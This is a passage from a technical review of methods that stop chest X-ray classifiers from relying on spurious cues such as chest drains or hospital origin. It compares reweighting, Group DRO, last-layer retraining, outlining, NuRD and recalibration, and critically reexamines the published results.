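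A better selection rule also cannot help if training produced no good version of the model. Kina and Petersen trained standard classifiers on the two frozen foundation models and chose the version either by validation loss or by the harmonic mean. For MedSigLIP, the harmonic mean on the test set was 0.694 when they chose by loss and 0.696 when they chose by harmonic mean. For MedImageInsight, it was 0.749 and 0.747, respectively. All the versions probably relied on drains to about the same extent.

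### Too few validation images

Group labels on the validation images remove the masking problem, but only if each group has enough images. Delzer and Bender tested correction methods with 800 training images and 200 validation images, including two validation images from each minority group. They chose models by the average of the four group accuracies, so one minority-group image could change the score by 12.5 points.

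On one set of tissue slides from two hospitals, a network with standard training had 99% validation accuracy. The validation set had two images from each of the two minority groups. The network misclassified both images from one group and classified both from the other correctly, which gave an average group accuracy of 75%. On a large balanced test set, its average group accuracy was 55%.

Trying more settings makes such luck more likely. A model that is right on 30% of misaligned images has less than a 1% chance of getting all four misaligned validation images right. But if a developer tries 50 such models and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets all four right is about a third. A model that is right on 80% of misaligned images would get all four right only 41% of the time.

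Delzer and Bender saw this pattern in methods that required long searches over settings. The validation score sometimes led to the wrong setting, and it usually overstated the test result. Group DRO and last-layer retraining have fewer settings to search and were less affected. Selection was still unreliable on a set of ovarian follicle images, which had more than two validation images per group. When the group labels came from clustering, selection was close to random.

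They conclude that so few minority images make model selection unreliable. Their data were synthetic squares, faces, tissue slides and follicles rather than chest X-rays or skin lesions, but an estimate from two images is just as unreliable whatever the images show. CXRMultisite's smallest validation group has about 34 images, which is much better but still gives only a rough estimate.

### What to report

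Developers with accurate cue labels and at least several dozen validation images in every group should select by worst-group accuracy. Otherwise, worst-class accuracy is the safest of the tested rules. For the chosen model, a report on pneumothorax detection should give:

- the accuracy and number of images for each of the four groups, at a cut-off fixed on the validation set
- the aligned and misaligned AUROCs separately, even if it also gives their harmonic mean
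- the sensitivity in patients without a drain, with the false-alarm rate in healthy patients without a drain
- the precision at the prevalence of the hospital where doctors would use the model
- the selection rule, the number of candidates and the size of the smallest validation group

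## Rebalancing methods on chest X-rays

The best-known methods for correcting a network that relies on a spurious cue change how much each image counts in training, without altering the images themselves. Most were developed on natural-image sets such as Waterbirds, and only a few studies have tested them on chest X-rays with a known cue.

### Class and group reweighting

Standard training counts every image equally, so in the invented set of 1,000 X-rays the 40 untreated pneumothoraces have 4% of the total weight. Class reweighting divides each image's weight by the number of images with the same diagnosis label, so the two classes count equally. Group reweighting divides by the number of images in the same group, so each of the four groups has 25% of the weight. Resampling creates the same balance by drawing images from rare classes or groups more often.

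Only group reweighting removes the association between drain and label. After class reweighting, images with a drain still have 80% of the weight among images with pneumothorax and 5% among those without. A network that detected only drains would do best by predicting a 94% probability of pneumothorax for images with a drain and 17% for images without one, compared with 80% and 5% under standard training.

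### Group DRO

Group DRO adjusts the group weights during training. In the procedure that Sagawa and colleagues introduced, each group starts with the same weight *q*. At every step, the program computes the average loss ℓ of each group in the current batch of images and updates the weights:

$$q_g \leftarrow \frac{q_g\,e^{\eta \ell_g}}{\sum_h q_h\,e^{\eta \ell_h}}$$

It then adjusts the network to lower the sum of the group losses, each multiplied by its *q*. The setting η controls how quickly the *q* values change. Yang and colleagues used 0.01 by default and searched between 0.001 and 0.1.

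On the invented set, the drain detector's loss is 3.00 on untreated pneumothoraces, 1.61 on healthy patients with a drain, 0.22 on pneumothoraces with a drain and 0.05 on healthy patients without one. If these losses stayed constant for 100 updates with η at 0.01, the untreated pneumothoraces would end up with 73% of the weight. In practice the network would improve on them, so their loss would fall and their weight would grow more slowly.

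### Just Train Twice

Just Train Twice (JTT) needs no cue labels on the training images. It trains a first network in the standard way for a limited time, collects the training images that this network gets wrong, and trains a second network that gives those images more weight. As Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues (2023), in *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting*, write it, the second loss is

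$$\lambda\times(\text{mean loss on the mistakes})+(\text{mean loss on the other images}).$$

If the first training run is too short, nearly every image counts as a mistake, and if it is too long, the network fits all its training images and makes no mistakes.

If the first network is the drain detector, its mistakes are exactly the 80 misaligned images. With λ = 1, these images have half of the total weight. The table shows each group's share of the weight and the optimal predicted probability of pneumothorax for a network that detects only drains.

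| | Standard | Class reweighting | Group reweighting | JTT, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax, drain | 16% | 40% | 25% | 9% |
| Pneumothorax, no drain | 4% | 10% | 25% | 25% |
| No pneumothorax, drain | 4% | 2.5% | 25% | 25% |
| No pneumothorax, no drain | 76% | 47.5% | 25% | 41% |
| Best output if a drain is visible | 80% | 94% | 50% | 26% |
| Best output if no drain is visible | 5% | 17% | 50% | 38% |

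JTT already overcorrects slightly here, since the presence of a drain now lowers the predicted score for pneumothorax, and a larger λ would make this worse. Developers therefore need some validation images with cue labels to choose λ and how long to train the first model.

All of these methods can lose their effect if the network has enough capacity to fit every training image. The loss is then close to zero in every group, and multiplying it by a weight changes little. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, found that on several datasets class and group reweighting got worse as training went on, so they also tested versions with early stopping.

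### Last-layer retraining

Last-layer retraining keeps most of the network. It rests on the observation that a network with standard training often learns features of the disease as well as the cue, but gives the cue too much influence in the final layer. In Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR), the best-known version, developers:

1. train a network in the standard way
2. discard its final layer and freeze the rest
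3. take held-out images that have cue labels and draw the same number from each group
4. compute the frozen network's features for these images
5. fit a new logistic regression, which is a simple weighted sum of the features turned into a probability.

Izmailov and colleagues repeat the last step ten times on different balanced samples and average the fitted weights, which makes the result more stable.

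The smallest group limits how many images the new layer can learn from. By the earlier estimate, the smallest validation group in CXRMultisite has about 34 images, so a balanced sample across the four groups would have about 136. Yang and colleagues used a ResNet-50, which produces 2,048 features per image, so a regression on 136 images needs strong regularization to avoid fitting noise.

Qiu and colleagues propose automatic feature reweighting (AFR), which does not require drawing a balanced sample. AFR trains a network on 80% of the training images, then refits the last layer on the other 20%, giving more weight to images for which the network originally gave the correct label a low probability. A penalty keeps the new layer close to the old one. Qiu and colleagues report strong results on benchmarks that include a chest X-ray dataset, but they claim to beat the best published scores only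 on Waterbirds and a text dataset.

### Which labels each method needs

Every method needs a diagnosis label for each training image, but they differ in the cue labels they need.

| Method | Cue labels on training images | Cue labels on held-out images |
|---|---|---|
| Class reweighting | None | To choose settings |
| Group reweighting | Every image | To choose settings |
| Group DRO | Every image | To choose settings |
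| Just Train Twice | None | To choose settings |
| Last-layer retraining | None | To fit the new layer and choose settings |
| Automatic feature reweighting | None | To choose settings |

Last-layer retraining suits the available chest X-ray labels best. For example, the hand-made tube labels for SIIM-ACR are too few for Group DRO but would be enough to refit a final layer, if developers keep the images they use for this out of the test set.

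### CXRMultisite without cue labels

Yang and colleagues ran these methods on CXRMultisite, in which the hospital predicts pneumonia. They tried 16 random settings for each method, chose the best on the validation set and trained it again with three random seeds. They also repeated the whole exercise with different amounts of cue information, the cue here being the hospital. Their summary tables give these scores, in percent:

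| Method | No cue labels | Cue labels on validation images only | Cue labels on training and validation images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 50.1 | 50.1 | 50.1 |
| Reweighting | 61.4 | 51.9 | 64.2 |
| Group DRO | 59.2 | 49.2 | 59.6 |
| Just Train Twice | 57.9 | 50.1 | 50.1 |
| Last-layer retraining | 60.8 | 56.1 | 53.5 |

The highest score without cue labels was 61.8, for a method that keeps the network's features and retrains its classifier on class-balanced data. All five corrections appear to score about eight to twelve points higher than standard training.

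Yang and colleagues treat these scores as worst-group accuracy, but for CXRMultisite they don't match the detailed tables, where standard training has a worst-group accuracy of 0.0% and an average accuracy of 98.3%. The summary and detailed figures agree for MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert. For a dataset of clinical notes, the summary score seems to be some kind of AUROC, since last-layer retraining has a score of 83.6, an average accuracy of 43.1% and an AUROC of 0.845. The CXRMultisite scores could be AUROCs too, in which case 50 would mean chance. But six methods with very different detailed results all have exactly 50.1 with a spread of 0.9, which would be an odd coincidence. It is safer not to treat these scores as worst-group accuracy.

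Even if the scores were worst-group accuracies, the gains in the first column would not show that any method had removed the cue. Without cue labels on the training images, group-based methods default to balancing the two classes. Group DRO then compares the loss on pneumonia images with the loss on all other images, without information about which hospital each image came from.

The detailed tables show the effect of class balancing. The results below come from runs where only the validation images had cue labels, so the methods could not balance groups during training. The last row is calculated for a program that identifies the hospital perfectly and predicts pneumonia for every image from the hospital with most of the cases.

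| Method | Average accuracy | Mean of the two class accuracies | Mean of the four group accuracies | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 98.3% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Group DRO | 90.2% | 90.4% | 50.2% | 0.0% |
| Just Train Twice | 94.1% | 82.2% | 55.2% | 0.0% |
| Last-layer retraining | 89.7% | 90.4% | 50.4% | 0.6% |
| Class-balanced classifier retraining | 90.4% | 90.2% | 51.2% | 1.1% |
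| Program that knows only the hospital | 90% | 90% | 50% | 0% |

Standard training produced a network that never predicted pneumonia, as expected given how rare the label is. Three of the four corrections produced networks that behaved almost exactly like hospital detectors, getting nearly all the aligned images right and nearly all the misaligned ones wrong. A developer who looked only at the mean of the two class accuracies would see an improvement from 50% to 90%.

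JTT ended up between the two. If its first network also predicted no pneumonia for everyone, its mistakes were all the pneumonia images from both hospitals, and giving those images more weight is a form of class balancing. The mistakes would not include the other misaligned group, pneumonia-free patients at the hospital with most of the cases.

### CXRMultisite with cue labels

When Yang and colleagues supplied the hospital labels for the training images too, the methods could balance all four groups, and worst-group accuracy rose slightly. The spreads are standard deviations over the three seeds.

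| Method | Average accuracy | Mean of the four group accuracies | Worst-group accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 98.3% | 50.0% | 0.0% | 0.931 |
| Reweighting | 88.0% | 56.7% | 19.4% ± 7.9 | 0.757 |
| Group DRO | 84.0% | 55.9% | 19.3% ± 13.7 | 0.794 |
| Last-layer retraining | 79.3% | 55.5% | 22.2% ± 9.9 | 0.789 |
| Classifier retraining with reweighting | 82.5% | 58.7% | 27.8% ± 11.4 | 0.811 |

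JTT is missing from the table because it doesn't use cue labels on training images, so its results were the same as before.

The drop in AUROC is a good sign here. A classifier given only the hospital would have an AUROC of about 0.90 on this mix, so a network that stops using the hospital has to lose some of its pooled AUROC. These networks evidently used the hospital less than the network with standard training did.

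But these methods still recognised pneumonia poorly. A coin toss for each image would give about 50% accuracy in all four groups, which is higher than the worst-group accuracy of any method in the table and not far below the best mean accuracy across the four groups. Only 7% to 13% of these methods' pneumonia predictions were correct.

The NIH network of Zech and colleagues had an AUROC of 0.750 on NIH images, where it could not use the hospital as a cue. If its scores for images with and without pneumonia followed bell curves of equal width, a suitable cut-off would classify about 68% of each group correctly. A network that ignored the hospital and detected pneumonia equally well should therefore have a worst-group accuracy near 68% on CXRMultisite, more than twice the best result.

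Misaligned pneumonia images are rare, which probably explains part of the shortfall. The training set has 574 of them among 338,134 images, so group reweighting must count each one hundreds of times as heavily as an image from the largest group. The network can then memorise them instead of learning what they have in common. The validation group is also so small that choosing between settings is partly luck. The large spreads between seeds fit this explanation.

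### NIH images with drain labels

Izmailov and colleagues tested the methods on the NIH collection ChestX-ray14, with pneumothorax as the label and chest drains as the spurious cue. They used a DenseNet-121 pretrained on ordinary photographs. Because pneumothorax is rare in the collection, they measured AUROC instead of accuracy. They computed one AUROC for healthy images against pneumothorax with a drain and another for healthy images against pneumothorax without a drain, and reported the lower of the two.

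Group DRO and group reweighting require drain labels, which the training images did not have, so the networks were trained with either standard training or class reweighting. The last layer of each network was then refitted on held-out images with equal numbers from each group.

Across all six datasets, including the X-rays, no special training method beat standard training by more than one or two points once both had a new last layer. The result is clearest on Waterbirds, where every method could be run. Retraining the last layer there raised worst-group accuracy from 68.8% to 91.1% for standard training, while Group DRO went from 90.6% to 90.0%. By this measure, the features that standard training had learned were at least as good as Group DRO's.

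This comparison is much weaker evidence on the X-rays. Class reweighting does not address drains, so we can infer little from its agreement with standard training about whether Group DRO would have learned better lung features.

The score also does not use drain labels on healthy images, so it could hide continued reliance on drains. Suppose only the pneumothorax images have drain labels, as in the audit by Oakden-Rayner and colleagues. Balancing can then give drained and undrained pneumothoraces equal weight, but it cannot change the share of healthy images with a drain. If that share is 5%, as in the invented set, drains would still be ten times as common among pneumothoraces as among healthy images, down from 16 times. Using drains would therefore still help the new last layer predict pneumothorax.

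Yang and colleagues compared balancing the features with balancing the final classifier on several datasets with a spurious correlation. Balancing the classifier raised worst-group accuracy by 8.1 points, while balancing only the stage that learns the features lowered it by 0.3. This supports the findings of Izmailov and colleagues, although most of the evidence in both studies comes from photographs.

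### SpurCon on CheXpert

In *SpurCon*, Nadir, Levi and colleagues (2026) tested a newer method and several older ones on 36,679 CheXpert images labelled either pneumothorax or "No Finding". The cue was CheXpert's "Support Devices" label, which covers any medical device, not just chest drains. Leaving out patients with other diseases probably strengthened the link between cue and label, as in the CheXpert images of Kumar et al.

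One method estimates the cue labels itself. An expert labels ten images from each of the four groups, 40 in all. BiomedCLIP, a network pretrained on biomedical images and text, computes the features of each image. The method averages the features of the 20 labeled images with a device and, separately, those of the 20 without. It then gives every other image the label of the nearer average.

It then freezes BiomedCLIP and trains a small network on top of it with a contrastive loss, which pulls the features of some images together and pushes others apart. The loss pulls hardest on images of the same patient with the same diagnosis, one with a device and one without. It pulls less when the device label is also the same, and least when only the diagnosis matches. A logistic regression that gives rare groups more weight makes the final prediction.

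The group sizes show how well the estimated labels worked. The second column uses CheXpert's own device labels, and the third uses the estimated ones for the same images.

| Group | Training and validation, CheXpert labels | Training and validation, estimated labels | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax, device | 16,018 | 16,401 | 844 |
| Pneumothorax, no device | 690 | 307 | 803 |
| No finding, device | 221 | 344 | 416 |
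| No finding, no device | 17,271 | 17,148 | 416 |

Although the estimated labels had a high AUROC (0.973), they put only 307 pneumothorax images in the group without a device, while CheXpert's labels put 690 there. If CheXpert's labels are right, at least 383 of those 690 images (56%) have the wrong estimated label. As with the drain detectors, the error rate can be low overall but high in a rare group. CheXpert's labels, which were mined from reports, may also be wrong.

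The test set has a much higher proportion of misaligned images, so its group scores are fairly precise, with a standard error of about two percentage points.

| Method | Pretrained network | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, no weights | BiomedCLIP | 35.6% | 63.9% | 0.690 |
| Just Train Twice | ResNet-50, ordinary photographs | 57.3% | 71.1% | 0.787 |
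| Last-layer retraining | ResNet-50, ordinary photographs | 58.6% | 69.3% | 0.755 |
| Logistic regression, group weights | BiomedCLIP | 71.0% | 80.0% | 0.888 |
| SpurCon | BiomedCLIP | 73.0% | 80.7% | 0.889 |

Nadir and colleagues' comparison varies the pretrained network as well as the correction method, though they present the result as a clear win over earlier methods. JTT and last-layer retraining started from a ResNet-50 pretrained on ordinary photographs, while SpurCon started from a network whose pretraining included biomedical images. Izmailov and colleagues found that pretraining has a very large effect on the quality of a network's features, so much of the gap may be unrelated to the correction method.

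The two logistic regressions are a fairer test because they use the same features as SpurCon. Adding group weights raised worst-group accuracy by 35.4 points, and contrastive training added another two. Two points is about eight images in the smallest test groups and about 17 in the largest. The published spread for SpurCon, 0.6 points over five seeds, again leaves out variation between patients.

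SpurCon's batch sampling may explain why the contrastive step added so little. For CheXpert, each batch had a balanced mix of groups, but the sampling did not favor images of the same patient, so the pairs the method depends on most, which show one patient with and without a device, were probably rare.

The cue definition also limits the result. An intensive care patient with an untreated pneumothorax may have a heart monitor or a feeding tube. That patient is then in the group "pneumothorax, device", together with patients who already have a chest drain. A good score on "pneumothorax, no device" would not show that the network finds an untreated pneumothorax in a patient with one of these other devices.

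### Distance from a usable classifier

The best of these results is SpurCon's worst-group accuracy of 73%. Nadir and colleagues do not say which group was the worst, but the figure means that sensitivity and specificity were at least 73% in every group. Suppose both were exactly 73% in an emergency department where 50 of 1,000 X-rays show a pneumothorax. The network would find about 36 cases, miss 14 and raise about 257 false alarms, so only about one alarm in eight would be correct. If both were 80.7%, the method's average accuracy, it would miss about ten cases and raise about 183 false alarms.

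The commercial product that Seah and colleagues tested had an AUROC of 0.986 on studies without a drain, compared with 0.889 for SpurCon. The two systems also differed in training labels and test images, so the gap does not measure the effect of the correction method.

Errors in CheXpert's diagnosis labels make the 73% hard to interpret. Two radiologists checked a sample of its pneumothorax labels for Rafferty and Rajan, and each rejected most of them. If the test labels are anywhere near that unreliable, even a perfect reader would score badly on the pneumothorax groups, and part of a method's gain could come from predicting the labelling software's mistakes. The rebalancing methods can't correct these errors because they change only how much each label counts.

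## Other ways to remove the cue: outlines, borders, internal features and recalibration

Rebalancing changes how much each image counts in training. Developers can also give the network more information about each image, penalise it for using a particular cue, or leave it alone and correct its output. These methods differ in what they require:

| Method | Extra information for training | Extra information for each new patient |
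|---|---|---|
| Outlines | Where the disease is on the positive images | None |
| Borders | A mask that separates the lungs from the rest of the image | None |
| Internal features | The features inside the network that respond to the cue | None |
| Recalibration | Drain labels on validation images | Whether the patient has a drain |

### Outlining the disease

A yes-or-no label records only whether an image shows a pneumothorax, so a network can lower its loss by finding the drain. An outline of the pneumothorax labels every pixel, so the parts of the drain outside the air count as negative, and marking them raises the network's loss.

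Saab and colleagues tested how precisely the air has to be marked. They trained networks on the SIIM-ACR X-rays with yes-or-no labels, boxes drawn around the air, or exact outlines of it, and gave them no drain labels. The table shows the AUROCs on their 1,000 test images.

| Training labels | All test images | Misaligned test images |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 0.909 | 0.455 |
| Boxes | 0.924 | 0.720 |
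| Outlines | 0.933 | 0.820 |

Only the second column shows a large difference. Moving from yes-or-no labels to boxes also involved a different type of network and randomly altered training images, so the change in labels may not account for all of the improvement. The box and outline networks had the same design and training procedure, so the gain of 0.10 between them is better evidence that precise location helps.

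A box drawn around the air often encloses part of the drain too. In the mathematical model that Saab and colleagues use to explain their results, shrinking the marked area can at first slightly increase the information the cue gives about the disease, and that information reaches zero only when the outline is exact.

Outlines cost more, but a developer may not need many. The next table gives the AUROC on misaligned images for smaller training sets.

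| Training images | Boxes | Outlines |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 0.654 | 0.656 |
| 1,100 | 0.685 | 0.701 |
| 2,200 | 0.715 | 0.749 |
| Full set | 0.720 | 0.820 |

Half of the 600 images showed a pneumothorax. Outlining the pneumothorax in each of these 300 takes 44 more clicks than a yes-or-no label. That adds up to under four hours of work, or about $370 at the rates Saab and colleagues assume. Boxes for the same images would cost about $8 and worked as well as outlines with 600 images, and outlines did better only when there were more images.

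Two training methods meant to make up for missing outlines raised the score to 0.679 and 0.697 with 600 images but did not improve it with 2,200. Hooper, Chen and colleagues argue in *A case for reframing automated medical image classification as segmentation* that developers should consider outlining more widely because training networks to outline now takes far fewer resources.

Even with the full set of outlines, the score on misaligned images was 0.11 below the overall score. Saab and colleagues suggest that the tip of the tube can lie inside the air, so an outline cannot separate the two, and that the tube's position shows roughly where to look. They also suggest that treated pneumothoraces may be larger and easier to see. There is little support for this last idea in the hand-labelled Munich images, where tubes were about equally common at every pneumothorax size.

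### Outlines in a hospital's own images

The Munich group tried the same approach on 3,062 of its X-rays of patients lying down. It published *Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs* in 2021 with staff of the manufacturer Siemens Healthineers. The paper compares two prototypes that first locate the edge of the collapsed lung and then compute a probability for the whole image. The AUROCs below are for pneumothorax on one side of the chest.

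| | Algorithm 1 | Algorithm 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Training images | 112,120 | 75,067 |
| Training images with pneumothorax | 4,992 | 3,993 |
| Share of these with an outline | 47% | 100% |
| AUROC, all test images | 0.726 | 0.877 |
| AUROC, pneumothorax with a tube | 0.767 | 0.892 |
| AUROC, pneumothorax without a tube | 0.601 | 0.831 |

These figures are consistent with each other, unlike those in the original drain audit. About 75% of the pneumothorax images had a tube, and the weighted mean of the last two rows matches the overall AUROC for both algorithms.

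The gap between drained and undrained cases fell from 0.166 to 0.061. For pneumothoraces wider than 1 cm, the gap was no longer significant for Algorithm 2. It remained for smaller ones, possibly because the annotators could outline only those large enough to trace.

Outlining only some of the pneumothorax images is not always enough. Algorithm 1 was trained with 2,349 outlines, yet it could not tell undrained pneumothoraces of any size from healthy patients with tubes. Its overall AUROC was also lower than the 0.778 of the best older network trained without outlines. The rest of its pneumothorax images had only report-mined labels, and the network could still learn to rely on the drain from those.

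Algorithm 2 dropped the report-mined positives, but other differences could also have narrowed the gap. Its training images came from several hospitals, including the one that supplied the test images. That hospital supplied only 3.4% of all the training images, but probably a much larger share of the positives. The group had identified 1,526 pneumothorax images and used 760 for testing, which left up to 766 for training, or 19% of Algorithm 2's positives.

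The group also describes splitting the data by image rather than by patient. The 1,526 images came from 1,066 patients, so some patients may have had images in both sets. The local training images included healthy patients with tubes, and even without outlines, these teach a network that a tube does not mean pneumothorax. Training the same network on the same images with and without outlines would separate the effect of the outlines from these other effects.

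Training an ordinary classifier to ignore the background has worked less well. *The Importance of Background Information for Out of Distribution Generalization* (2022) tested methods that penalise a network for using anything outside the abnormal region. They reduced the network's reliance on spurious features but did no better than standard training on medical images. These methods still train the network to give one label per image, whereas Saab and colleagues trained it to mark the disease itself. That may explain the different results, but the background can also contain real signs of disease, which the penalty would discard.

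### Using the border as a stand-in for the hospital

An expert has to draw the outlines for every positive image. When the cue is a trace of the hospital, developers can instead use the part of the image where no disease should appear. Puli and colleagues did this for pneumonia, using a mixture of CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR in which the hospital matches the label in 90% of training images and 10% of test images. They treated everything outside the lungs as the cue, so they needed no hospital labels. Their method, nuisance-randomized distillation (NuRD), has two stages.

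The first stage breaks the link between border and label. In one version, a network learns to predict pneumonia from the border alone, and its output sets the weight of each training image:

$$\text{weight}=\frac{p(y)}{p(y\mid z)}$$

Here *y* is the image's label, *z* is its border, *p*(*y*) is the share of images with that label, and *p*(*y* | *z*) is the probability the border network gives that label. An image gets a low weight if its border makes its label look likely.

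Both classes are the same size in this training set, so *p*(*y*) is 0.5. If the border reveals the hospital perfectly, an aligned image gets a weight of 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 and a misaligned one gets 0.5/0.1 = 5. The 11,202 aligned images then have a total weight of about 6,220, and so do the 1,244 misaligned ones. The result is the same as group reweighting with perfect hospital labels. The other version instead uses a generative model to produce images in which border and label are unrelated.

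Weighting has an advantage over cropping the borders because it removes the link between the hospital and the label wherever in the image the hospital shows. Zech and colleagues found that most regions of an X-ray reveal the hospital, including parts of the lungs, and cropping would leave those traces in place. Cropping or erasing can also do harm if it affects one class more than the other. *SilverLining*, a 2026 paper on preprocessing, warns that a network can learn the pattern left by the removal as a new cue. The paper proposes processing the images of every class in the same way, and reports a rise in AUROC from 0.72 to 0.77 on chest X-rays from different institutions.

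The border can contain legitimate evidence, such as fluid that extends past the lung mask, and the weights will cancel that evidence along with the hospital's traces. The method also needs some images in every group, so it would not work on the early COVID-19 collections.

### The independence penalty

Weighting alone can fail when one measurement mixes the disease with the cue. Puli and colleagues illustrate this with two measurements, each with some random noise:

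$$x_1=y-z,\qquad x_2=y+z$$

After weighting, the cue *z* does not predict the label *y* on its own. But *x*₁ still predicts *y*, so a network may learn to use it. If *z* rises with *y* at another hospital, *y* and *z* partly cancel in *x*₁, which then predicts *y* poorly. The sum *x*₁ + *x*₂ is safe to use because the cue cancels out, leaving 2*y*. On an X-ray, the brightness of the lung could behave like *x*₂, since it depends on both the patch of pneumonia and the hospital's scanner settings.

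The second stage therefore adds a penalty to the loss that pushes the network towards features *r*(*x*) satisfying

$$I\big(y;\,z\mid r(x)\big)=0.$$

Here *I* is mutual information, the amount of information one quantity gives about another. The condition means that once the network's features are known, the border gives no further information about the label. A network that used only *x*₁ would violate it, because *x*₁ and *z* together give a better estimate of *y* than *x*₁ alone.

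Puli and colleagues prove that features meeting this condition never predict worse than a guess made without the image, however strong the link between hospital and label is and whichever way it runs. Their results on the reversed test set were:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Standard training | 37% |
| NuRD, better version | 61% |
| NuRD, other version | 41% |
| Guessing | 50% |

The weaker version still scored below chance. With 400 test images, the standard error is about 2.5 percentage points, so sampling error is unlikely to explain the result, and this network probably still used the hospital as a cue. The proof concerns predicted probabilities rather than accuracy, and it assumes that training meets the condition exactly, which a real network does only approximately.

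The better version raised accuracy from well below chance to 61%, which is above chance but far too low for a clinic, though shrinking the X-rays to 32 by 32 pixels limits what any method could achieve. The two versions differed by 20 points, so how a developer breaks the link matters as much as the decision to break it.

### Finding the drain inside the network

Borders don't help with a drain, because it crosses the lung. Another approach is to look for features in the network that represent the drain and stop the final classifier from using them. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026), Fel, Kowal and colleagues tried this at Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models.

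The experiment used 1,152 CheXpert images, half with both a pneumothorax and a drain and half with neither. The drain therefore predicted the label perfectly, and there were no misaligned images to reweight. RAD-DINO, a frozen network pretrained on X-rays, turned each image into 768 numbers, and a linear classifier predicted the label from them.

The team looked for features that respond to drains in four steps:

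1. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that describes each patch of an image with a small selection from a list of 12,288 features.
2. They kept the 120 features that best separated pneumothorax images from the others.
3. For each feature, they gave a language model (Claude Opus 5.5) the five X-rays on which it was most active, with the active areas highlighted, and asked for a score from 0 to 10.
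4. They kept the features that scored 8 or more.

They ran this with two sets of instructions. In the first, they named the drain as the problem and asked how specifically each feature marked a tube or line, which left 24 features. In the second, they never mentioned drains and asked only whether each feature marked something that is not evidence of pneumothorax, which left 38 features, including 18 of the 24. Besides drains, the longer list included heart monitor leads, text printed on the image and black strips along its edge.

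The team then used the chosen features to rank a separate pool of 600 X-rays. Within each diagnosis, they took the 40% of images on which the features were most active and the 40% on which the features were least active. The difference between the average RAD-DINO outputs of the two sets gave a drain direction, *v*. They also tried up to eight directions at once, since drains enter from either side and at different angles.

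In the simplest version, the classifier minimises

$$\text{classification loss}+\lambda\,(w\cdot v)^2,$$

where *w* holds the classifier's weights and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If *w* · *v* is zero, a change along the drain direction has no effect on the score. The frozen network still detects the drain, but the classifier no longer uses that direction.

Worst-group accuracy was 33.3% for standard training and 56.0% for the same classifier trained on images with all four groups balanced. Fel and colleagues report that several versions of their method matched or exceeded the balanced result when using more than one direction. They plot the method's scores but don't give the numbers.

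The paper calls this "ceiling" performance, but that ceiling is 56.0%, close to chance. With 25 images in each test group, the standard error is about ten percentage points, so the test cannot show that any version beat balanced training. Such a small test also tends to underestimate worst-group accuracy, so the balanced classifier's true accuracy may be about two thirds in each group.

The search for drain features also depended on drain labels, although the language model never received any. The team had used them to balance the pool of 600 X-rays, which included 300 misaligned images. They also chose the penalty strength and the number of directions by worst-group accuracy on validation images, whose drain labels came from a detector. A developer without drain labels could do neither, and the experiment does not test how well the method works in that case. The company that reported the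 result also developed the method.

### Recalibrating the output

The last method does not retrain the network. Kina and Petersen note that standard training fits a network's probabilities to the prevalence in each group. If 75% of the training images with a drain show a pneumothorax and 25% of those without one do, the network learns a starting probability of 75% or 25%, which it then adjusts based on how the lungs look. When the link between drains and pneumothorax is weaker than in training, its probabilities are too high for patients with a drain and too low for the others.

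The correction moves both groups to the same prevalence. For a score *r* from a group with prevalence π_g, the score at a reference prevalence π* is

$$f(r)=\frac{\dfrac{\pi^*}{\pi_g}\,r}{\dfrac{\pi^*}{\pi_g}\,r+\dfrac{1-\pi^*}{1-\pi_g}\,(1-r)}.$$

Take a patient with a drain and a score of 0.75, and another without a drain and a score of 0.40. With a reference prevalence of 0.5, the scores become

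$$\frac{0.667\times0.75}{0.667\times0.75+2\times0.25}=0.50,\qquad \frac{2\times0.40}{2\times0.40+0.667\times0.60}=0.67.$$

After the correction, the patient without a drain now ranks higher. The other patient's score was exactly what the network would give for a drain and no other evidence, so the correction removes all of it. The score for the patient without a drain was well above the 0.25 that the network would give for the absence of a drain alone, so the appearance of the lungs must have raised it.

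Kina and Petersen fit separate calibration curves on the validation set for images with and without a drain and weight the two classes equally, which has the same purpose as applying the formula directly. The table shows mean AUROCs over ten runs on CheXpert. The two foundation models stayed frozen, with a small classifier trained on top. The models' documentation does not list CheXpert among their training data.

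| Network | Output | Aligned | Misaligned | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | Original | 0.995 | 0.226 | 0.37 |
| DenseNet-121 | Recalibrated | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| MedSigLIP | Original | 0.893 | 0.568 | 0.69 |
| MedSigLIP | Recalibrated | 0.757 | 0.874 | 0.81 |
| MedImageInsight | Original | 0.898 | 0.642 | 0.75 |
| MedImageInsight | Recalibrated | 0.730 | 0.893 | 0.80 |

For the DenseNet, the misaligned AUROC rose by half a point while the aligned one fell by more than a quarter. The drain had produced most of the original aligned AUROC of 0.995, so the fall does not reflect a loss of skill. Kina and Petersen conclude that the network had already learned features of the disease and that the problem was its final classifier, which agrees with the results on last-layer retraining.

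Recalibration does not make the network better at reading lungs, however. It raises or lowers the scores of all patients with a drain together, and separately does the same for those without one, so the order within each group stays the same. In an emergency department where nobody has a drain, the recalibrated network would rank patients exactly as the original did. Recalibration helps when a ward ranks patients with and without drains in one list, or applies one cut-off to both groups.

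### How it compares with other corrections

Kina and Petersen also tried a correction during training, which adds a penalty when the average score of pneumothorax patients with a drain differs from that of pneumothorax patients without one, and does the same for healthy patients. The penalty needs drain labels for training but not for later patients. It did better than recalibration on MedImageInsight, with a harmonic mean of 0.828 against 0.803, but worse on MedSigLIP, with 0.759 against 0.811. Applying both corrections together lowered the harmonic mean on both models, and they leave explaining this to later work.

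On the DenseNet, last-layer retraining reached a harmonic mean of 0.56, against 0.73 for recalibration. Recalibration had an advantage in this comparison because it uses each test patient's drain status, while last-layer retraining uses only the image. On SIIM-ACR, recalibration also beat the box method of Saab and colleagues. But the outline version of their method clearly beat the box version in their own test, so it remains unclear whether recalibration can replace outlines.

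### Drain status and small test sets

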